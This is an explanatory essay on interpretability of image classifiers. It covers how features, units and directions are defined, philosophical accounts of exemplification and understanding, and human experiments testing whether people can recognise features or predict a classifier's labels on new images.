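# How people understand the visual features learned by image classifiers and apply them to new images

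## What it means to understand a learned visual feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "traffic light". Almost all current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn to tell a robin from a sparrow without anyone writing out the rules. A training procedure runs the network on a large collection of pictures that people have labeled and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. During training, the network acquires features, which are measurable patterns in pictures that it uses to compute the label. Some features are easy to guess, such as edges, curves or fur, but others surprised the people who found them.

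Here, a person understands a feature when they can look at a picture they have never seen and tell whether the feature is there. "Understanding" could also mean being able to name the feature, knowing how the network computes it, or just feeling that the examples make sense.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A color image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each made of many simple elements called units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units in the first layer take pixels as inputs, and units in later layers take the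 activations of the layer before. After thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in a classifier called InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that units in the early layers respond to edges and curves, and units in later layers respond to things like floppy ears and wheels.

An activation can describe part of an image or the whole image. Many newer networks cut the image into square patches and compute a list of activations for each patch, so a 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches yields 196 lists. To get one number for the whole image, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) take the highest activation among its patches.

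The last step is another weighted sum. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from images to real numbers, for instance one that measures how "furry" a picture is. For a yes-or-no label, their classifier gives each feature *f* a weight *w*, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and answers according to whether the total for an image *x* is positive or negative:

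b + w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + …

In a deep network, the features in this sum are the activations of the next-to-last layer.

An invented robin classifier shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose it has only two features at the end. One returns 1 if the picture contains a reddish breast and 0 if not, and the other does the same for birch bark. Give the breast a weight of 3 and the birch a weight of 1, and set the bias at −2. A robin on a lawn scores 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the classifier answers "robin". A birch with no bird in it scores 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so it does not. Now swap the two weights. The robin on the lawn scores −1 and the empty birch scores 1: the classifier misses the bird and labels the tree. On a robin sitting in a birch, both versions score 2. If every robin in the training pictures sat in a birch, and no other picture had a birch or a reddish breast in it, both versions would get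 every training picture right. (Real features return graded values, and a real classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest.)

The definition of Ilyas and colleagues is very broad and includes functions that no classifier uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered two narrower definitions. The first limits features to properties that people can understand. They were reluctant to accept it because a network may well rely on something nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold. The second, which they adopted tentatively, counts as a feature any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. The first definition is unsuitable for asking whether people can understand features, because it makes them understandable by definition. It seems better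 to keep the broad definition and add the condition that the classifier uses the feature, so that a feature is a function from images to numbers that the classifier uses in reaching its label.

Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and for something in the picture, such as the curve. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses terms from philosophy of mind to separate the two, calling the first the vehicle and the second the content. A function connects them by taking a picture as input and returning an activation. A person trying to understand the feature wants to know the content.

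### Units, directions and ways of showing them

The simplest place to look for a feature is a single unit, but a feature may also lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units in one layer. If the units have activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the activation along a direction with weights v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …, so a single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the others 0.

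Researchers turned to directions because many units are hard to interpret on their own. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so a high activation doesn't show which of them is in the image. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

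One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that networks have more features than units. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If most features are absent from most pictures, a network can store many of them along these directions and tolerate a little interference. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. It is less clear how far this carries over to large classifiers. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

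Directions can be hard to understand too. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding them, favor sets in which only a few directions are active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a direction can meet the mathematical conditions and still not match anything a person would recognize.

Few people could read a feature off a table of weights, so researchers show it in other ways, of which four are common:

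- Top-activating images are the pictures in a dataset on which the feature's activation is highest.
- A heat map is an overlay that marks which regions of a picture mattered for an activation or a label.
- A feature visualization is a synthetic picture. The procedure starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels so as to raise the activation as far as possible.
- A name is a short description in words, such as "reddish breast".

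In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) combined the first three, showing participants a visualization, nine top-activating images and a heat map for each image. Participants then either clicked where they thought the feature appeared in a new picture or described the feature in their own words. The tasks are separate because a person may be able to point to something they cannot describe, or vice versa.

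### Intelligible without a name

As part of a theory of how examples work, Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, defines a feature as intelligible if people can map it onto new instances. The clicking task comes close to testing this. By this definition, people can understand a feature without being able to name it, and feeling that they understand it is not enough. That feeling is also a poor guide to whether they can recognize the feature. Of the six models that Colin and colleagues compared, participants were most confident describing the features of DINOv2 but worst at locating them. Automatic measures are not an obvious substitute for asking people, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that the established ones do not correlate with one another or with a score designed to imitate a human reader.

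A feature that people had no ready word for is a good test of the definition. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when an image has high spatial frequency on one side and low spatial frequency on the other. Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness changes across an image, so it is high in fur and gravel and low in blurred or smooth areas.

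The top-activating images for one of these units include the metal lattice of a microphone and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, both sharp against a blurry background. The unit also responds where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so it would be wrong, or at least incomplete, to conclude from the first two images alone that it detects the outlines of objects. To identify the feature more precisely, Schubert and colleagues drew artificial pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated them and varied how much the two patterns differed in frequency. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen units together covered all orientations.

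They also traced the weights and found that all the units draw on the same two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine texture and one to coarse texture, but arrange the two differently in space. Eight of the twenty units in the next layer with the strongest connections to the family help to detect boundaries of some kind. So the classifier uses transitions between fine and coarse texture as one clue among several to where an object ends. Three other networks have similar units about a third of the way through their layers.

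Anyone who has followed the description could probably point to where these units would respond in a portrait with a blurred background, even though people do not consciously sort objects by transitions in spatial frequency. Schubert and colleagues relied on their own analysis and did not test this with viewers. Independent research gives some reason to think people can use the cue. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found neurons in mice that closely parallel these units. They also cite earlier work in which people used spatial frequency to tell object from background, often taking the finer-textured region to be the object.

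Whether the transition now counts as a human concept depends partly on the definition. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, the transition became a human concept once researchers could describe it to each other, though it was presumably intelligible before then.

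### Recognizing, predicting and reporting correctly

Suppose someone has seen an explanation of the robin classifier and now looks at a new photograph. Three things can then go right or wrong, and they are easy to confuse.

Human transfer is a person's ability to use what the explanation showed to tell whether the feature is in a new picture. Generalization is whether the classifier's feature still predicts the label in new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues measure this by scoring the true label *y* as +1 for a robin and −1 for anything else, rescaling the feature f(x) so that its average is zero, and averaging y·f(x) over many pictures. A positive result means the feature is useful for predicting the label. The result depends on which pictures are used, so a feature can be useful in one collection and useless in another. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly shows what the classifier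 responds to.

For the version of the classifier that relies on the birch, a heat map highlights the white trunk, and the viewer concludes that the classifier uses birch bark. This explanation is faithful, and the viewer can easily find birches in new photographs. But in a region where robins perch in hedges, the birch no longer predicts robins. Freiesleben mentions the same kind of failure in a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. The explanation still serves its purpose, because a person who can spot the birch can predict which photographs the classifier will get wrong.

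Someone who looks at the same classifier's top-activating images might see a robin in every one and name the feature "reddish breast". That name is wrong, because the feature responds to the birch, though the name is easy to apply and reddish breasts predict robins rather well. A viewer who learns it may get every answer right on a transfer test marked against the name, but will be wrong about the robin on the lawn and the empty birch if the test is marked against the feature's real activations. Only marking against the activations measures whether the viewer understands the feature, and it works only if the test includes pictures in which the bird and the tree appear separately.

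The version that relies on the breast can fail differently, because the viewer may misidentify the feature. Suppose the top-activating images all show robins facing the camera, and the viewer takes the feature to be "bird seen from the front". The images do have the highest activations, and the breast does predict robins in new places, but the viewer will report the feature in a sparrow that faces the camera and miss it in a robin seen from the side.

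Faithfulness is hard to check. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: it must activate when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. A feature visualization provides evidence only about the first condition. Schubert and colleagues stress that every pixel that differs from the initial noise does so because the change raised the activation. This shows that the picture causes the activation, but not that the activation affects the label. In experiments that Freiesleben reviews, removing units that seemed to represent a concept reduced performance on a class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes the small average drop as evidence against the idea that single units represent concepts. The drop could also be small because many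 units overlap in representing the same concept. Researchers matched up to 37 units in one network to "airplane", so removing one might do little harm, though Freiesleben doubts that removing all 37 would do much either.

One can run the check on the robin classifier by editing the picture. A picture of a robin in a birch scores 2 in both versions. Painting out the tree lowers the score to 1 in the version that relies on the breast, which still classifies the picture as a robin, and to −1 in the version that relies on the birch, which does not. Painting out the breast instead swaps the results.

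## How an example conveys a feature found in other images

Three of the four common ways to show a feature use pictures, and any picture has many properties besides the one that matters. A photograph of a robin also shows a branch, a pose, a certain light and perhaps a watermark. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin sets out a theory of how people get from a single example to a property that many things share, through a relation she calls exemplification. Her standard case is a paint company's sample card, which both has a color and refers to it, so a customer can use the card to choose paint for a wall.

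Mann applied the theory to image classifiers. She asked why a given classifier puts certain images in a class such as "robin". The class is a set of images, not of birds, and it includes images the classifier mislabels as robins. The account also applies, with little change, to a single feature if we replace the class with the images that strongly activate that feature.

### From one picture to a set of pictures

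The first of five elements that Mann identifies in the theory is instantiation, which means that an example must have the property it exemplifies. Anyone can make a pencil represent a robin by declaring that it does, but the pencil exemplifies a property of robins, such as the exact shade of the breast, only if it has that property too.

An example must refer to whatever it is an example of, as well as have the relevant property. The same photograph of a robin in a birch can be an example of "robin" in one collection and of "birch" in another. Mann thinks reference is easy to establish, because a label is enough and people usually consult an explanation with a particular question in mind. But the label or question establishes only which class or unit the picture stands for, not which of its properties matters. Nobody chose what the robin classifier would respond to, unlike the color on the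 paint company's card, which the company chose.

Typification is the step that lets a viewer apply a feature to new images. An example that exemplifies a reddish breast groups together all the images that have one, and no others, in a set philosophers call an extension. The idea fits yes-or-no properties best. Real activations are graded, so the viewer also needs some sense of how red a breast must be to count, which a single image can hardly convey.

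Examples are also selective. A drawing in a field guide has to show the robin in some pose and at some size, but it plays both down to emphasize the breast. Elgin goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that scientific models ought to neglect some details because too much information hides the pattern. In *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, Briesen (2021) describes her broader account of understanding as non-factive, meaning roughly that understanding can rest on things that are not strictly true. On such a view, a drawing can be tidier than any living robin without being worse for it, as long as it shows the breast accurately.

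The last element, interpretation, causes most of the difficulty. A viewer has to work out which properties the example exemplifies. Elgin separates these from inert properties, which are irrelevant, and from scaffolding, which helps the viewer but isn't part of the message, like the arrows some field guides print beside a bird's markings. Someone who concludes from a field guide that robins are flat has mistaken an inert property for an exemplified one. Anything that makes these properties easier to tell apart is called stage setting. For instance, an ornithologist can point to the robin's breast, or put the robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher so that the differences stand out. Choosing a better example also helps. The paint card is easy to interpret because it shows little besides the color and customers know what such cards are for.

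The viewer must also work out which images share the property. A reddish breast and face in one picture might appear in all the images in the class, in the typical ones, or in only a few. The viewer can rarely tell which from the picture alone, because the answer depends on how someone chose or made it. Suppose a classifier accepts robins with gray, olive or brown upperparts. One picture can show only one of these colors, and a viewer who assumes the whole class has that color will wrongly reject robins with the other two. Three pictures would fix that, but a classifier may have learned more variations than dozens of pictures could show.

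### The photograph and the field guide

Mann's main distinction is between samples and exemplars, illustrated by an imagined beginner who wants to know why birdwatchers assign certain birds to a species. The beginner first looks at a sample, a photograph of an atypical bird surrounded by several other unfamiliar birds, and then at an exemplar, a field guide drawing that emphasizes a typical bird's distinctive markings and leaves out the rest. (Mann uses "exemplar" more narrowly than Elgin, who applies it to anything that exemplifies.) Both can be accurate, but they differ in how much help the viewer needs to read them correctly. Mann treats this difference as a matter of degree, and a well-chosen photograph could be an exemplar. Still, Roger Tory Peterson, an ornithologist known for his field guides, defended drawings on the grounds that a photograph depends on the light, the angle and luck,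 while an artist can remove clutter and show each marking clearly.

According to Mann, a good example highlights the properties that matter and leaves out the irrelevant ones. An example can usually do both, but some irrelevant properties are impossible to leave out. An image meant to show only a shape must still have some color, and a viewer may need a note to ignore the color.

It should also be clear which images an exemplar represents. If a skin cancer classifier learned mostly from pictures of light-skinned people, an exemplar of "melanoma" may not show how the classifier behaves on darker skin, and a doctor would need to know that. The properties an exemplar shows must be relevant to the user's purpose. These are usually the properties that most influence the label, but someone looking for a fault in the classifier may care more about a minor one.

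The remaining requirement is that the property be intelligible, so that people can spot it in new images. Unlike the other requirements, this one depends on the feature and the viewer as well as on the picture. A designer can add arrows or remove a background, but neither helps if the viewer cannot see the property at all. The viewer need not have noticed the property before, since an example can introduce it, as when a paint card makes someone aware of a shade they had never told apart from its neighbors. This makes intelligibility hard to test. If a viewer fails on new pictures, the feature may be unintelligible, or the example may be poor. One would have to try several kinds of example before concluding that the feature is unintelligible.

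Some classes, such as "animal" or "fruit", are hard to exemplify with a handful of pictures. In other cases, showing the picture would do harm. A Google app once labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Engineers needed to know this, but Mann doubts that it would be acceptable in every setting to show an exemplar of what the classifier had learned.

### How the common methods compare

Several methods explain a class by choosing real images from it. Some select prototypes, each typical of one cluster of images, and one of these methods adds "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly. Others pick the images that most affected training, or those that most strongly activate a unit. The viewer knows roughly that such a set stands for typical members of the class, and several images can cover more variation than one. But the set doesn't show which properties matter.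 A person who sees nine robins will assume that the bird matters, even if the classifier relies on a watermark in the corner. Mann therefore counts these explanations as samples, but allows that they may often work well enough.

Heat maps give viewers more guidance, since the colored overlay shows which regions matter to the classifier. But a region has many properties, and the overlay doesn't show which of them matter. If it covers a white birch trunk, the classifier may be responding to the bark, to the whiteness or to any pale upright shape, in which case it would also respond to a pale fence post. Heat maps are also poorly suited to showing properties of the whole image, such as its contrast. And most heat maps explain one decision about one image, so it is unclear which other images the explanation applies to.

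Anchors is meant to address the problem of scope by finding patches of an image that are enough, with high probability, to produce the same label wherever they appear. A patch gives the viewer a rule for new images, though it is often hard to tell how closely a new image must match it. Mann considers heat maps better than sets of real images for stage setting, but does not think they can explain a whole class. Most heat maps were not designed to do so.

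Feature visualizations come closest to her exemplars. The procedure builds a picture to raise an activation, so the picture should contain less irrelevant detail, and it concerns the class or unit as a whole. If the researcher constrains the picture only loosely, it tends to be surreal, with several distorted, overlapping birds that are hard to connect with real ones. Tighter constraints make it look natural but bring back properties that merely accompany the relevant one.

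Mann argues for this ranking but did not test it on viewers. The argument relies heavily on the idea that a picture with fewer inert properties is easier to interpret. That is plausible for a field-guide drawing, where everything left on the page is familiar, but less obvious for a synthetic image with nothing familiar in it. Combining methods may matter more than ranking them, because a heat map can show viewers where to look in a real photograph and a visualization can suggest what to look for there.

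### Could anyone make such exemplars?

Mann considers three reasons to think that exemplars are out of reach for current classifiers. One is that the features may be too foreign for people to understand. Adversarial examples suggest this, because a change too small for a person to notice can lead a classifier to a wrong and apparently random label. Mann cites evidence that people and classifiers are sometimes more alike than this suggests. Some adversarial images also mislead people who have little time to look. In a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people correctly predicted a classifier's labels for adversarial images when they chose from a restricted set of options. Bau and colleagues found units that match familiar concepts such as snow, houses and ovens.

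This evidence is limited. A participant could choose the right label from a short list by overall resemblance, without identifying the property that led the classifier to it. Units for snow show only that some features are intelligible, which a skeptic can accept. Mann concludes only that it is too early to call classifiers hopelessly opaque. There is also evidence of predictive features that people cannot see, so people can probably understand some features and not others.

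She adds that if the features turned out to be unintelligible, probably no other explanation of image classification would work either. This claim seems too strong. Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that people can grasp things they cannot see, such as bacteria, as long as they could work out unaided how to use a suitable instrument. Similarly, a researcher might measure an invisible feature by computer and predict the label from the result. This would be an achievement, but not human transfer, because the researcher would be reading an instrument rather than using what an explanation showed.

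Another worry is that the features are too abstract to depict. Buckner, a philosopher, argues that deep networks learn features that do not depend on size, pose, location or rotation. If so, the classifier's representation of a robin has no particular posture, but any drawing of a robin must show one. Mann answers that the picture is a tool for understanding the representation and does not have to be a copy of it. A picture that exemplifies "has a beak" must show the beak at some angle, but the viewer can learn to ignore the angle, just as ornithologists can work from pictures of particular birds.

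In principle, an example can convey a feature found in other images, but only if the viewer knows which properties of the example to ignore. One picture cannot show that the angle of a beak is irrelevant. Several pictures with beaks at different angles can suggest it, though each picture has other irrelevant properties of its own. Viewers have to find out which properties are irrelevant to each feature, because even those that often don't matter, such as orientation, sometimes do. A viewer who ignored orientation when judging what a high-low frequency detector responds to would be wrong about many pictures.

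This raises the worry that making an exemplar requires the understanding it is meant to give. An ornithologist can draw a good robin because she already knows what sets robins apart. Mann replies that examples can pass on what an expert already understands, but can also be a source of new understanding. She cites researchers who studied some 10,000 units of a classifier and computed for each a picture that strongly activates it. The procedure did not require them to know beforehand what a unit responded to.

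That reply works well for examples in general but less well for exemplars. Mann defines an exemplar as something designed or chosen to prevent misreading, which is hard to do without knowing the right reading. Researchers may instead first learn from examples what a feature is, then make clearer examples for other people. The artificial patterns that Schubert and colleagues drew to characterize the high-low frequency detectors could serve as these clearer examples. Mann acknowledges that the procedure has to be sound, and researchers also have to check their reading before they teach it.

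### Is judging new cases enough?

According to Mann, a viewer who knows which images share the exemplified property can judge whether a new image is one of them. Mann considers this ability an important part of understanding, but not all of it. She draws on philosophers who think understanding is more than having true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarizes Alison Hills's view that understanding involves "cognitive control". For example, someone who understands why it is right to give to charity can see how the reason supports the conclusion and draw further inferences from it, while someone who only accepts the reason on another person's word may be unable to.

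Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, gives a plainer case. A woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and spills her coffee. A friend who wasn't there can learn from a witness that the knock caused the spill, but may still not see whether a harder knock would have spilled it too, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm calls the ability to see how things would go if something were different a "modal sense or ability". James Woodward, in his work on explanation, similarly argues that understanding involves being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

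These abilities go beyond recognizing a feature, which is enough to understand the feature but not to understand why the classifier gave its label. Someone studying the invented robin classifier might spot reddish breasts and birch bark perfectly in any photograph and still not know whether painting out the tree would change the label. That depends on the weights, which recognizing the features does not reveal.

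Strevens makes much the same distinction. He argues that to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognize its instances, and that this is only a first step toward understanding why something happens. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can pick out primes and do almost nothing else with them, yet the child knows exactly what a prime is. How well a person grasps a property depends on how accurately they recognize its instances and how wide a variety they can recognize, but not on how fast they do it. By this standard, a viewer who finds the reddish breast only in robins that face the camera has only a limited grasp of the feature.

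Strevens also found cases in which people recognize a property very well and still seem not to grasp it. He invented the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone who has memorized the list 17, 19, 23 and 29 can identify every thrime without knowing what makes a number a thrime. Similarly, chicken sexers sort male from female chicks by small differences they are barely aware of, and this skill appears to add little to their grasp of what a male chick is. Strevens therefore revised the account to require that people recognize a property through the same knowledge and abilities that let them think about it.

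The revision matters when a viewer has learned, through long practice with feedback, to tell which photographs activate a certain unit but has no idea what they are going by. The feature seems intelligible to this viewer on Mann's definition, but on Strevens's revised account the viewer may have little grasp of it if they think of it only as "whatever that unit responds to". Mann's definition seems better for deciding whether people can apply a feature, because applying it may not require further insight. However, because the viewer doesn't know what they are going by, they could not warn a colleague about birches.

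A person can also have the richer ability and be wrong. Grimm imagines a shaman in the coffee shop who believes that he made the cup spill by willing it. The shaman's story is coherent, and he can answer what-if questions. He would say that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he had not willed it to spill. Grimm grants him subjective understanding, since his explanation fits with everything else he believes, but not objective understanding, which also requires a more or less correct picture of the world. A viewer who thinks that the birch feature detects reddish breasts likewise has subjective but not objective understanding.

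Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes a special ability. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that it takes the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts her point, even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice if it were green. Kareem Khalifa also considers the abilities ordinary. If understanding is close to ordinary knowledge, telling someone that a feature responds to birch bark may be enough to explain it, provided they know what birch bark looks like. If understanding is more like a skill, they may need pictures and practice. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats practical understanding as a matter of skill and holds that skills, unlike mere abilities, are specific to a task, learnable and partly under a person's control. A description seems to be enough for a property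 with a familiar name, but much less adequate for one like the transition between fine and coarse texture, which most people would want to see.

People may understand single features without understanding the classifier. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object to the common strategy of explaining AI systems piece by piece because it fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and they think safety requires that understanding. The robin classifier has two features and two weights, so a person could learn all of it in a few minutes. In a network with thousands of features, a person could learn to recognize many of them and still not know which ones would determine how the network classifies the next image.

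## Testing whether people can apply explanations to unseen images

Recognizing a feature in a new image and predicting the classifier's label for that image are different abilities, and researchers test them with different experiments. To test recognition, they show people images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then ask which of two new images activates it. To test prediction, they give people explanations of labels the classifier has already assigned, then ask them to predict its labels for new images.

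### Choosing between two new images

Suppose an experiment concerns a unit that responds to birch bark. Nine reference images on one side of the screen activate the unit as strongly as any in the dataset, and all show woodland scenes with white trunks. Nine images on the other side activate it least, and all show plates of food. Two new photographs appear in the middle, a birch beside a lake and a bowl of soup, and the participant must choose the one that strongly activates the unit. They click 1, 2 or 3 next to that photograph to show how confident they are, and the screen then shows which choice was right. A person who guesses will be right half the time.

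Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to find out how much feature visualizations help. For units from InceptionV1, they used either visualizations or photographs as references. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures in 1,000 categories, and were intended only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with visualizations and 92 percent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no references, they did little better than guessing, so the two new images alone did not reveal the answer.

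In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants who had experience with neural networks did no better than those who had none. The researchers also tried showing only one strongly activating image, and people chose correctly 65 percent of the time when it was a visualization and 73 percent when it was a photograph.

These results count against Mann's ranking, which put feature visualizations closest to the ideal exemplar and treated sets of real images as only samples. They aren't conclusive, because the right answer was always a real photograph from the same extreme end of the dataset as the real references. That photograph may resemble the references in lighting, framing and background as well as in the feature, and a visualization offers few of those extra clues.

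By 2023, image classifiers had become much larger and more accurate. It seemed possible that their units had also become easier to understand, since a network with more units might not have to pack several features into each one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and some had learned from about one million images, others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

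Scale alone did not improve people's scores. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every model, and they did no better on newer models than on InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Photographs again helped more than visualizations in every model for which the researchers tried both. Even a study of this size covers only a small sample of units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

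A score of 80 percent also applies only to new images that activate a unit most strongly. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but took the new images from around the 99th percentile of activation, where they still activate the unit more than about 99 percent of images do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were visualizations. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions.

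Part of the reason may be that even nine extreme examples do not show how faint a feature can be and still activate the unit. A unit might also respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to others. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and took this as a sign that the harder images belong with the easy ones. This seems like weak evidence, because a polysemantic unit could have an equally smooth spread if, say, most cat faces activate it more than most car fronts do and the two ranges overlap.

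The test also cannot show whether a person has identified the right property. It would need to include a choice between a robin on a lawn and an empty birch to distinguish a viewer who relies on the reddish breast from one who relies on the birch bark. That choice is unlikely to appear because the test takes its images from opposite extremes. The test also doesn't use the classifier's labels, so people may find a unit easy to recognize even if it contributes almost nothing to the classification.

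### Getting the answer by elimination

People may not even need an idea of what the unit detects to choose the right image. In the birch and soup example, a participant could ignore the woodland scenes, notice that the weakly activating images all show food, and reject the soup. Colin and colleagues give a real trial in which it is obvious from the weakly activating images that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can therefore rule out the new image of corn, even though it is hard to put into words what the strongly activating images have in common.

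In 2026 they ran a control experiment to measure how much elimination matters. They repeated the test with two models from the 2023 study: ResNet-50, an older type of network, and ViT-B/32, which processes an image in patches. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so a participant who relied on them would have to guess. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. Both results are too far above the 50 percent expected from guessing to be explained by luck.

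Elimination helps more with one model than with the other, which distorts comparisons between them. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 looked easier to understand. If 60.0 percent is the real starting point for ResNet-50, the strongly activating images added 23 points. They added 26 or 27 points for ViT-B/32, depending on rounding, which reverses the ranking.

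However, the reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, which ignores that ResNet-50 had less room for improvement. If people can get 60 percent of trials right by elimination and guessing, only the other 40 percent can show any further understanding, and 23 points is 57.5 percent of that. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 gives 26.4 ÷ 46.4, or 56.9 percent, so the two models are practically tied. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but a much weaker reason to believe the opposite one.

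Elimination does not explain all of the correct choices. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating images still chose correctly 73 percent of the time. Weakly activating images also provide a useful contrast, much as a red-breasted flycatcher helps a beginner see what is distinctive about a robin, so leaving them out to prevent elimination would lose that benefit. The clicking task used by Colin and colleagues avoids the problem because it has no second image to reject.

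### Predicting the classifier's label

To predict a label, a person must recognize the features and also know how the classifier weighs them, and an experiment on labels covers both steps at once. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built one to compare methods for making heat maps. (Colin is also the first author of the 2026 study.)

Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images, each with the classifier's label and a heat map of the regions that mattered for that label. They then saw seven new images without heat maps and predicted the classifier's label for each. They could still look at the training images from that round, so that the test would not depend on memory. The researchers left heat maps out of the test because a heat map can reveal the label. For example, if a method colored every "husky" picture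 red and every "wolf" picture blue, people could predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

Two other groups served as comparisons. One trained on the same images and labels without heat maps. The other saw heat maps that marked eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any overlay would help by making people pay closer attention.

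A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's label, even when the classifier is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which covers explanations for bird classifiers, scores participants this way and keeps this score separate from whether they identified the bird. A birdwatcher who names the bird correctly may still fail to foresee a mistake that a beginner predicts without knowing the bird. To stop people from doing well just by naming the animal, Colin, Fel and colleagues chose images for their two animal tasks so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and someone who always gave the true label would score 50 percent. The HIVE study instead had people pick the correct one of four predictions, which tests whether explanations help them notice errors.

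The result is a utility score, which compares people who had explanations with people who did not. After K training images, it is

Utility-K = (share of correct predictions with explanations) ÷ (share of correct predictions without)

The overall score combines the three rounds and equals one group's average accuracy divided by the other's. For example, people who trained with Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heat maps, scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent on the husky task, an average of 82.5 percent. People who trained without heat maps averaged 61.6 percent. The utility of Grad-CAM on this task is therefore 82.5 ÷ 61.6, or 1.34. A score of 1 would mean the heat maps made no difference.

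The classifier in the first task had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape, so participants had to find subtler clues in the veins or edges. The third used ImageNet images of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. About 240 people took part in each task after screening. The table gives the utility scores, with an asterisk where people did significantly better than without heat maps.

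| Heat map method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heat maps helped with the huskies, helped a little with the leaves and did not help with the foxes. No method was best on all three. Saliency, which marks individual pixels, tied for worst on the huskies and for best on the leaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest that the size of the feature matters, because scattered pixels can make it hard to see that the whole of a large background is important, while the patches that Grad-CAM and Occlusion mark are too broad to pick out a fine leaf vein.

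A low score on such a test does not show which step failed. People may have misread the heat maps, or found the right features but not known how the classifier weighs them. Also testing the same people on the individual features could separate these cases.

### Where to look and what to look for

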